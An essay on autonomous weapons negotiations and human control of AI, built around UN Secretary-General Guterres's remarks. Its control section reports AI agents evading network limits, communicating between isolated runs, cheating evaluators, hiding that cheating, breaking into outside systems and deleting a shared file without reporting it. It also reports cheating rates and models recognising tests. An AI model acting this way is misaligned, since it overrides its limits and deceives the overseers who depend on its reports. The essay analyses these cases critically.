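The same gap in responsibility exists for ordinary weapons, though. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Nobody stood trial, even though people had made the decision to fire. The United States later agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. If the worry is that nobody answers for mistakes, a rule that states must pay for every unlawful death would help the victims of both autonomous and ordinary weapons. The responsibility argument is a better reason for such a rule than for a ban.

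### The law of war

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions. A camera may be good at recognising a tank but bad at telling when its crew has surrendered. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder still, because the value of destroying a bridge can change within an hour if the enemy retreats.

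The strongest objection to a ban is that machines might make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is certain, and that it feels no anger or desire for revenge. Soldiers set a low standard in some respects. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted mistreating one.

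Russia made a similar argument in September. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harm of war, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

No army has published error rates for people and machines in comparable fighting, which would settle the question. The closest evidence is from air defence. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which work largely automatically, shot down a British jet and an American jet over Iraq, killing three airmen. Their crews were supposed to catch such errors but had only seconds to do so. An enemy will also try to fool the software, and a trick that works on one drone will work on every drone with the same software until someone fixes the flaw.

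A lower error rate also might not save civilians. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill a civilian in 2% of attacks and machines in 1%. If machines make attacks so cheap that an army carries out 1,000 instead of 100, the number of civilians killed by mistake rises from two to ten. The army might argue that the extra attacks also helped it win the war sooner.

The reply to Arkin therefore depends on facts that nobody has. If tests showed that machines were clearly better at sparing civilians, the duty to take precautions would become a reason to use them. Opponents would then have to rely on Hinds's argument about dignity and accept that a ban might lead to more civilian deaths.

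### Escalation and nuclear weapons

In a November 2025 resolution, a General Assembly committee expressed concern that autonomous weapons could start an arms race, lower the threshold for conflict and spread to armed groups (quoted in Salisbury CND, *UNGA passes resolution on use of Autonomous Weapons*, 2025). Leaders may go to war more readily if they expect few of their own soldiers to die. Machines could also respond to each other faster than people can stop them.

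Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, compared this with the stock market in *Army of None* (2018). On 6 May 2010 trading programs helped drive American share prices down steeply within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused one important market for five seconds, but nobody can impose a pause on two hostile armies.

Uncrewed weapons may also prevent escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, it might kill 150 people and Iran had only destroyed an unmanned aircraft. A dead pilot would have made that decision much harder. But people flew that drone remotely, and a person decided how to respond to its loss. The case is a good argument for keeping crews out of danger, but it offers little support for letting machines choose targets.

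Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that integrating AI with nuclear command, control and communications would be "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua. He said only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed on that principle in 2024.

The disagreement is about the rest of the nuclear command system. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. A rule that a human must decide to launch would not have helped if Petrov had believed the computer. A 2025 draft resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command passed in committee by 118 votes to 9, with Russia, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, according to the UN. Nuclear states may be reluctant to accept limits on warning and communications systems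 even if they don't intend to automate the launch.

### Use in recent wars

The public evidence that autonomous weapons have killed people is weak. The case campaigners cite most often is from Libya in 2020. UN investigators reported in 2021 that one side had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters, and that the drones could attack without a data link to their operator. The investigators didn't establish that the drones had chosen targets by themselves, or that anyone had died that way. In *UN fails to agree on ‘killer robot’ ban*, Dawes (2022) was right to write only that such weapons "may have killed" people.

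The evidence from Ukraine is stronger for drones with less autonomy. Both sides use drones that can follow a chosen target after jamming cuts the link to the operator. In 2023 the Ukrainian manufacturer Saker said its drones had already attacked without human oversight on a small scale. Saker has a reason to exaggerate what its drones can do, though perhaps less reason to invent something so controversial.

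The best-known reports from Gaza are about software that recommends targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* cited six unnamed intelligence officers who had used a system called Lavender. They said it had listed up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. First-hand accounts from six officers are good evidence, but outsiders can't check the numbers.

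NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year. That figure covers drones in general, and NPR describes those in use in Sudan, Ukraine and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still controlling them remotely. In July, UNRIC carried a UN News story that called killer robots "already the norm" on the battlefield, but NPR's description fits the public evidence better.

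Secrecy makes all of this hard to judge. Wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, but rarely whether a person approved its last attack. Autonomous killings may be more common than the evidence suggests, and treaty inspectors would face the same difficulty.

### The negotiations

Most governments want rules. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025) records a vote of 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, a year later. The United States switched its vote from yes to no. Neither resolution is binding. The 2025 one asked the countries in the CCW to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations".

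The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any of them can stop a decision. It hasn't produced a new weapons law in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in *The Guardian*. Its expert group met for 30 days over three years and adopted a report on 4 September 2026. The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, called it "a monumental result". Austria was less happy, because a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes and the group had deleted important paragraphs.

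The draft from the previous December suggests what a treaty might contain. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the draft, users should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and the weapon shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly by itself. Someone should be able to switch it off in time, or it should deactivate or destroy itself. Many of these limits are "should" provisions, and the prohibitions mostly repeat existing law.

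Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reported in August that more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. But by early September, American and Russian opposition had made diplomats doubt the outcome of the talks, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

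The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a video message, Guterres asked the delegates for a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Russia held up the first day with a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, 2026, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*). The United States then proposed five years of talks about optional guidelines, NPR reports.

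*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of the week, though Løvold clearly favours a treaty. A majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions, and at about 2 a.m. on Saturday they offered to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding.

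Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", the words Guterres had asked for. By 3:30 the second phrase was gone from the text, and the delegates had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Because that also requires consensus, Russia or the United States can still block a binding text.

Reports disagree about who else resisted. Grenada Chronicle names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, and cites two EU diplomats who add Britain, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye. The diplomats cited by *The Guardian* counted NATO states, China and Iran among the supporters of a new convention. Britain and Türkiye are both in NATO, so at least one list is too simple. Some governments may have supported a treaty in principle but resisted this mandate. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes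 the softer outcome to Russia.

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. Russia adds that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Both also have military reasons. A weapon that needs no radio link is valuable against an enemy who jams radio signals, and neither country wants to give it up while the other might keep it. The US government had already refused a limit on lethal autonomous warfare in its contract with Anthropic, so it is unlikely to accept a similar limit from 127 other countries.

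China may give up little by supporting a ban, because hardly any army would want the weapons China considers unacceptable. In a 2022 paper, it described these as weapons that, among other things, can evolve by themselves and cannot be stopped once started.

Supporters of a ban could pursue it outside the CCW. The Future of Life Institute (2018), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, notes that the CCW also failed to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, and that willing countries then made their own treaties. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* explains that supporters could also turn to the General Assembly, where a majority can decide.

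The 1997 landmine treaty is an encouraging precedent in some ways. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. If Russia stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its neighbours would face similar pressure.

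A treaty under the CCW would also not cover one of the dangers in Guterres's wider argument. The convention applies to armed conflict and excludes riots and similar disturbances. A president who replaced his soldiers with loyal machines, as in the coup scenarios, could use them against protesters without breaking the convention, although he would violate human rights law.

### Two countries or every armed group

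In Bridgetown, Guterres said that two countries and a few companies hold the capacity to weaponise AI. The next day he told the Security Council that military AI capabilities are "within the reach of both states and non-state armed groups". He apparently saw no contradiction between the two claims, since in the same speech he complained again that a handful of countries and companies have too much power.

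Both claims can be true if they are about different abilities. Using frontier models to sort the intelligence from a whole war takes data centres and engineers that few countries other than the United States and China have. A drone that recognises a truck and dives into it needs only a camera, a small computer and freely available software. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups.

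Taken literally, though, the Bridgetown claim seems wrong. The two countries he meant were presumably the United States and China, but Israel and Türkiye also make weapons that can choose their own targets. The Security Council claim also needs qualifying. An armed group may obtain a drone with target recognition, but it is unlikely to run a system like the Pentagon's Maven.

If only two countries mattered, a ban would need few signatures, and the two could monitor each other's compliance. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based medium-range missiles and let inspectors count them. But inspectors couldn't verify a ban on autonomous weapons by counting them, because a software update can turn a remotely flown drone into an autonomous one overnight. A ban would also depend on the US government, which opposes it. The few companies that supply the technology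 could refuse to provide it, but when Anthropic tried that, the Pentagon switched to its competitors.

If anyone can build these weapons, no single government can stop their production, and armed groups don't sign treaties. A ban might then work like the one on chemical weapons. Nearly every state has joined it, but a Japanese sect still made sarin and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Even so, the ban has kept most armies from stockpiling the gas and companies from selling it. Autonomous weapons would be harder to control, since their cameras, motors and software all have civilian uses. But armed groups get many of their weapons from states, so a ban on making and exporting finished autonomous weapons could reduce the supply.

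Countries that obeyed the ban would need protection from groups that didn't. The Red Cross proposal would let those countries keep the guns that shoot down drones.

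## What it would mean for humanity to keep control

In Bridgetown, Guterres also spoke about controlling AI beyond weapons. According to Dominican Republic Post, he would advise his successor that properly controlling AI is necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world". allAfrica quotes him as saying that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety".

"Cannot" must mean "must not" here, since developers can improve a model faster than they learn to make it safe. The two statements are also about different things. An engineer who can stop a model has some control over its safety, but that doesn't mean humanity has control over the world.

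Many people want humans to stay in control of AI but don't specify which humans. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, has the support of a trade union institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies. Such different groups can agree on this goal partly because it leaves open who would be in charge and of what.

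### Three kinds of control

Operators control a system if they can direct it, stop it and correct it. Public institutions control developers if courts, regulators or parliaments can find out what a company is doing and make it change. People in general control the direction of society if what they want affects how they end up living.

Any of these forms of control can fail while another holds. In October 2023 a driverless car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. Cruise, the car's operator, did not want it to drag her but failed to stop it. California still had control over Cruise, and three weeks later it suspended the company's permits to run cars without drivers.

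Conversely, an AI company's engineers may be able to stop an unreleased model within seconds, while no government knows the model exists.

People in general may have no control over AI even when its operators and the state do. A dictator might order surveillance software from companies that obey him. The software would work as intended, but the people under surveillance would have no say.

People can also change the direction of a technology without a regulator. In 2013 Google began selling glasses with a built-in camera. Many people disliked being filmed, some bars banned the glasses, and Google stopped selling them to consumers in 2015, although no government had told it to.

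Guterres is talking mainly about operators when he mentions safety, and about people in general when he mentions "our world." His proposed framework, which includes independent oversight, would mostly strengthen public institutions.

### Evidence on control by operators

The most serious incident of 2026 began at OpenAI, which was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks between May and July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined it in a September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The agents got around limits on their network access and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps. The agents were looking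 for answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

For the brief, the Panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, earlier research and an investigation by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. It did no experiments of its own. The Panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

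Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The AI agents involved were undergoing training and tests, but they broke into real systems at Hugging Face.

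The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It found that stopping these agents did not ensure that people could control more capable ones. According to the news outlet Rudaw, the Panel had already warned in July that there was no scientific guarantee of human control, and reported that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. But Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) reports that the Panel also warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric.

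Two organisations have measured how often AI agents cheat, or "reward hack", by taking a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the task properly. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December, which covers 20 models on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. Gray Swan counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose or crossed a boundary it should have respected.

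In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space shared by several programming teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking tasks, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters. It counted as cheating any attempt to break the rules or go beyond the task, such as searching the internet for a published solution or attacking a computer that wasn't a target. The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi reports in *最新安全评估报告* (2026) that GPT-5.4, for example, tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs.

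| Test | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, ordinary tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| | Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |
| UK institute, hacking tasks | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 9.1% |
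| | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 11.4% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 12.6% |
| | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 14.1% |

The two tests used different tasks, so the table doesn't show that OpenAI's newer model cheats less than its older ones. Gray Swan's rates are also averages, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2. A business could fairly easily avoid one scenario known to cause cheating, but would find it harder to handle a 4% chance of cheating in everything the agent does.

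Even at the best rate, 0.8%, an agent that did a thousand such tasks a day would cheat about eight times a day. At 62.8%, it would cheat 628 times. The wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. The British institute likewise thought that cheating depends largely on how a developer trains a model.

Cheating is hard to detect afterwards. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models the institute tested would not admit to cheating when asked. Researchers who read the models' written reasoning also missed some cases. In one run, an error in the set-up made the task impossible. The model kept trying, then wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute. This set off a security alarm but did no damage.

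*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the worry that behaviour that does minor harm, such as deleting a file, will also appear where more is at stake. There is some evidence for this in Anthropic's finding in August, reported by InternetUA, that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were under control because they were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and it was very unlikely to have missed a severe misalignment. One possible weakness it listed was that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. If a model behaves well only in tests, the results will make it look safer than it is. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out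 that Anthropic had also raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

In October, three METR researchers assessed this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

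The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the company's argument more than its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

A model's limited abilities are only a temporary reason for confidence. In November, METR again judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If models speed up the development of their successors, limited abilities will keep people safe for less time.

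In all these cases, people stopped the agents once they knew what the agents were doing. It is less certain that they would find out in time with a more capable model.

### Evidence on control over developers

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) think the Panel misplaced the blame. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that OpenAI's agents did what the company had built them to do. They say OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, left them without legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, the failure was the company's poor security, and the remedy is to make the company pay for the damage.

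Tucker and colleagues also object to describing software as if it had motives. The Panel wrote, for example, that agents had willingly risked their own reward for the benefit of the group. It had explained that words such as "cheat" and "try" were only shorthand for observable behaviour, but Tucker and colleagues thought it didn't keep to that meaning. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the word "rogue".

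They are right about responsibility. Guterres made a similar point at the Security Council the day after Bridgetown, warning that AI must not become "a convenient alibi" for avoiding accountability, according to Xinhua. But OpenAI can be to blame for what its agents do even if they are hard to control, and it still needs to understand how they behave. Liability gives a company a reason to take care, but it helps less if nobody knows which precautions work. The Panel added that it may be difficult to prove what caused a loss, and that a single company might be unable to pay for a very large one.

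Public institutions also need to know what happens inside a company, and currently they depend heavily on its permission to find out. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank.

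Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few people, and by its own account some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The biggest difference from banking is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the first results of this arrangement. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative because it might have helped other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe what was missing. Outsiders learned more than they would have from Anthropic alone, but they have to trust METR on the most important points. A government with the legal right to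 see the evidence could check those points itself.

### How people could lose influence without a rebellion

Even if every model obeyed and every company followed the law, people in general might still lose control. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argued this in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. Their argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at the moment, though far from perfectly.
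2. One reason is that people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, shopping and going on strike. Another is that they can't function without people, who do the work, pay the taxes and pass on the ideas.
3. As AI gets better and cheaper than people at most tasks, companies and governments will replace people with it. Those that don't will fall behind those that do, so this can happen even if nobody wants the overall result.
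4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. Voting and shopping also lose force, because people without wages have less to spend, and automated companies can use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them.
5. Normally, one institution can correct another. Voters can make a government restrain companies, for instance. But if the government lives on the taxes of AI companies and voters get their political views from AI systems, neither is well placed to correct anything.
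6. People could eventually lose so much influence that they can't change course, even if their lives are getting worse.

Taxes are an example of how the fourth and fifth steps might work. Rich countries get about half of their tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions, mostly on wages. If AI did most paid work and a few companies earned most of the income, unemployment would no longer cost the government much revenue. A finance minister would then worry less about unemployment and more about one of those companies moving abroad.

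One objection is that people can have influence without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the most powerful voters in many democracies. Kulveit and his colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet tried to keep its democracy when hardly anyone works.

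Oil states are the nearest comparison, and the evidence from them is mixed. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. It put much of the money in a public fund that parliament controls. This suggests that a country with strong institutions can get rich without relying on its people's work and still serve them. But Norwegians never stopped working and paying taxes, so Norway tests only part of the argument.

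Others object that obedient AI would protect people's interests. It could explain to a voter what a bill would cost her, or negotiate with her landlord. That would help her in her own dealings, but a problem that everyone helps cause needs a joint solution. A shop owner whose AI warns him about mass unemployment may still have to dismiss his staff to compete with the shop next door. Democracies do solve some problems of this kind, such as child labour. AI could help people organise for a new law, but it could also help the companies that would lose from the law fight it.

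The argument also depends on how much AI will replace people. Past machines destroyed many jobs, but people found new ones. That could happen again if there is enough work that AI still does badly or that customers prefer a person to do. If AI becomes better than people at the new jobs too, history is a much weaker guide. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, would give voters more time to respond, but it might also mean that no single event alarms them enough to act.

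A more basic objection is to Guterres's word "maintain", because humanity probably does not control the direction of the world now. Most governments have said for decades that they want to limit global warming, yet the COP31 climate talks collapsed shortly before Guterres spoke. The industrial revolution also happened without anyone voting for it. If humanity has only partial control, AI might reduce it, but it could also increase it, for example by helping governments reach and verify agreements.

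Kulveit and his colleagues describe how this loss could happen but do not estimate its likelihood. The step from usefulness to influence is plausible but unproven, and the rest of their argument depends on it. If they are right, tests of frontier models would not detect the problem, because every model could pass. Governments would have to track other measures, such as workers' share of national income and the share of tax revenue that comes from a few companies.

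### What the developers' warnings are worth

In Bridgetown, Guterres pointed to the developers' own warnings. Two months earlier, on 23 September, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had addressed the Security Council. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both asked governments for safeguards and said that no single company or country should hold the power of AI. Elon Musk of SpaceX also called for slower development that month.

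These men see new models months before the public does and hear about failures that never become news, so they are good witnesses on whether models follow instructions. They have no special knowledge of whether democracies will adapt to mass automation or whether rivals will keep an agreement. Altman's remark about losing "the future" is partly a claim about such political questions.

They also have commercial interests. When a company warns that its product is dangerously powerful, it also tells investors that the product is powerful. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the biggest stock market launch ever, according to Al Jazeera. Safety rules can be easier for a large company to afford than for a newcomer. A general slowdown might also keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though this explains Musk's position less well because his models are not in the lead.

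But warnings also frighten some customers and invite regulation, and people tend to trust a statement more when it could harm the speaker. The developers' actions are better evidence than their words, and here their record is poor. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause, then announced a new AI company in July. Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, but told senators in 2025 that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year.

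Amodei could reply that a company that slowed down alone would only let less careful ones take the lead. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, so that each could check whether the others were keeping their promises. Anthropic has admitted them, which is some evidence that he is sincere. The reply would be stronger if Anthropic had said how much it would slow down, and under what conditions.

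People who reject a slowdown have interests too. Dominican Republic Post names Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among them. Huang sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, and Zuckerberg's company is trying to catch up with its rivals. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development, and his government wants the United States to win the AI race. Better reasons to oppose a slowdown are that it could postpone medical discoveries that would save lives, and that a pause observed only by cautious countries might make things worse.

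Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, sensibly concluded from the warnings that the developers were saying the problem "cannot be left to them", as he told the Security Council. Accepting this doesn't require trusting the developers' forecasts, because the British institute and Gray Swan, which don't sell the models, have measured some of the same behaviour. Guterres would have made a stronger case by citing those tests. His appeal to the developers is also awkward because he thinks a few companies have too much power, and their chief executives were helping to set the Council's agenda.

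### Whose control

In September, Guterres told the General Assembly that the next phase should include the "responsible pacing" of AI development, as Moyo reports. To set the pace everywhere, someone would have to know where the large data centres are, including those in the United States and China, know what they are computing, and be able to order any of them to stop.

A body with those powers could control AI more thoroughly than any company does today. Its leaders could hold back a country they disliked, exempt their friends or keep the best models for themselves. Guterres's call for control can therefore conflict with his warning about power. An overseer strong enough to control the pace of AI development would concentrate power taken from companies and states, but one as weak as the voluntary framework he proposed would let companies develop models as fast as they like.

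Governments faced a similar problem after the Second World War. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the UN with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect every country. No state could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet government expected the Americans and their allies to dominate the authority, so it rejected the plan. It tested its own bomb three years later.

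Supporters of strong oversight can answer that nobody has to hold all of these powers. Nuclear inspection divides them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors report what they find, a board of 35 governments decides whether a country has broken its obligations, and the Security Council decides on penalties. An AI body could separate testing, judging and enforcement in the same way, which would make it harder for one group to abuse them. But a body divided this way may not act at all. The agency reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, and North Korea exploded a nuclear device in 2006.

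Rivals could also check each other without a central authority. Guterres compared AI with the Cold War, when hostile powers set up arrangements to avoid misunderstandings and catastrophe. The United States and China could each agree to limit the training of their largest models and let the other verify compliance. Satellite images can reveal big data centres, but not whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to select advertisements. Inspectors would need computer records, which may contain commercial and military secrets.

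Companies have made a small start. In a pilot study between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR, an outside organisation, assess the risks from agents they used internally (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). Governments that suspect each other of planning a war would be much harder to persuade to allow this. And if Washington and Beijing did reach an agreement, those two governments would decide how fast AI develops, and Barbados, like every other country, would still have to accept it.

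A third answer is to put the overseer under rules of its own. These could require it to publish its reasons, let companies and countries appeal to a court, and end its powers after a few years unless governments renew them. Its experts would have to declare their financial ties. The Scientific Panel has already had trouble with such ties, although it only gives advice. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after a newspaper reported links between the Panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

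These duties would mean little if nobody could enforce them, and the UN is normally immune from lawsuits. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but the courts dismissed the case because of this immunity. Haiti and Barbados belong to the same regional community, so a Caribbean government that had to accept an AI overseer might want to know in advance which court could hear complaints against that overseer.
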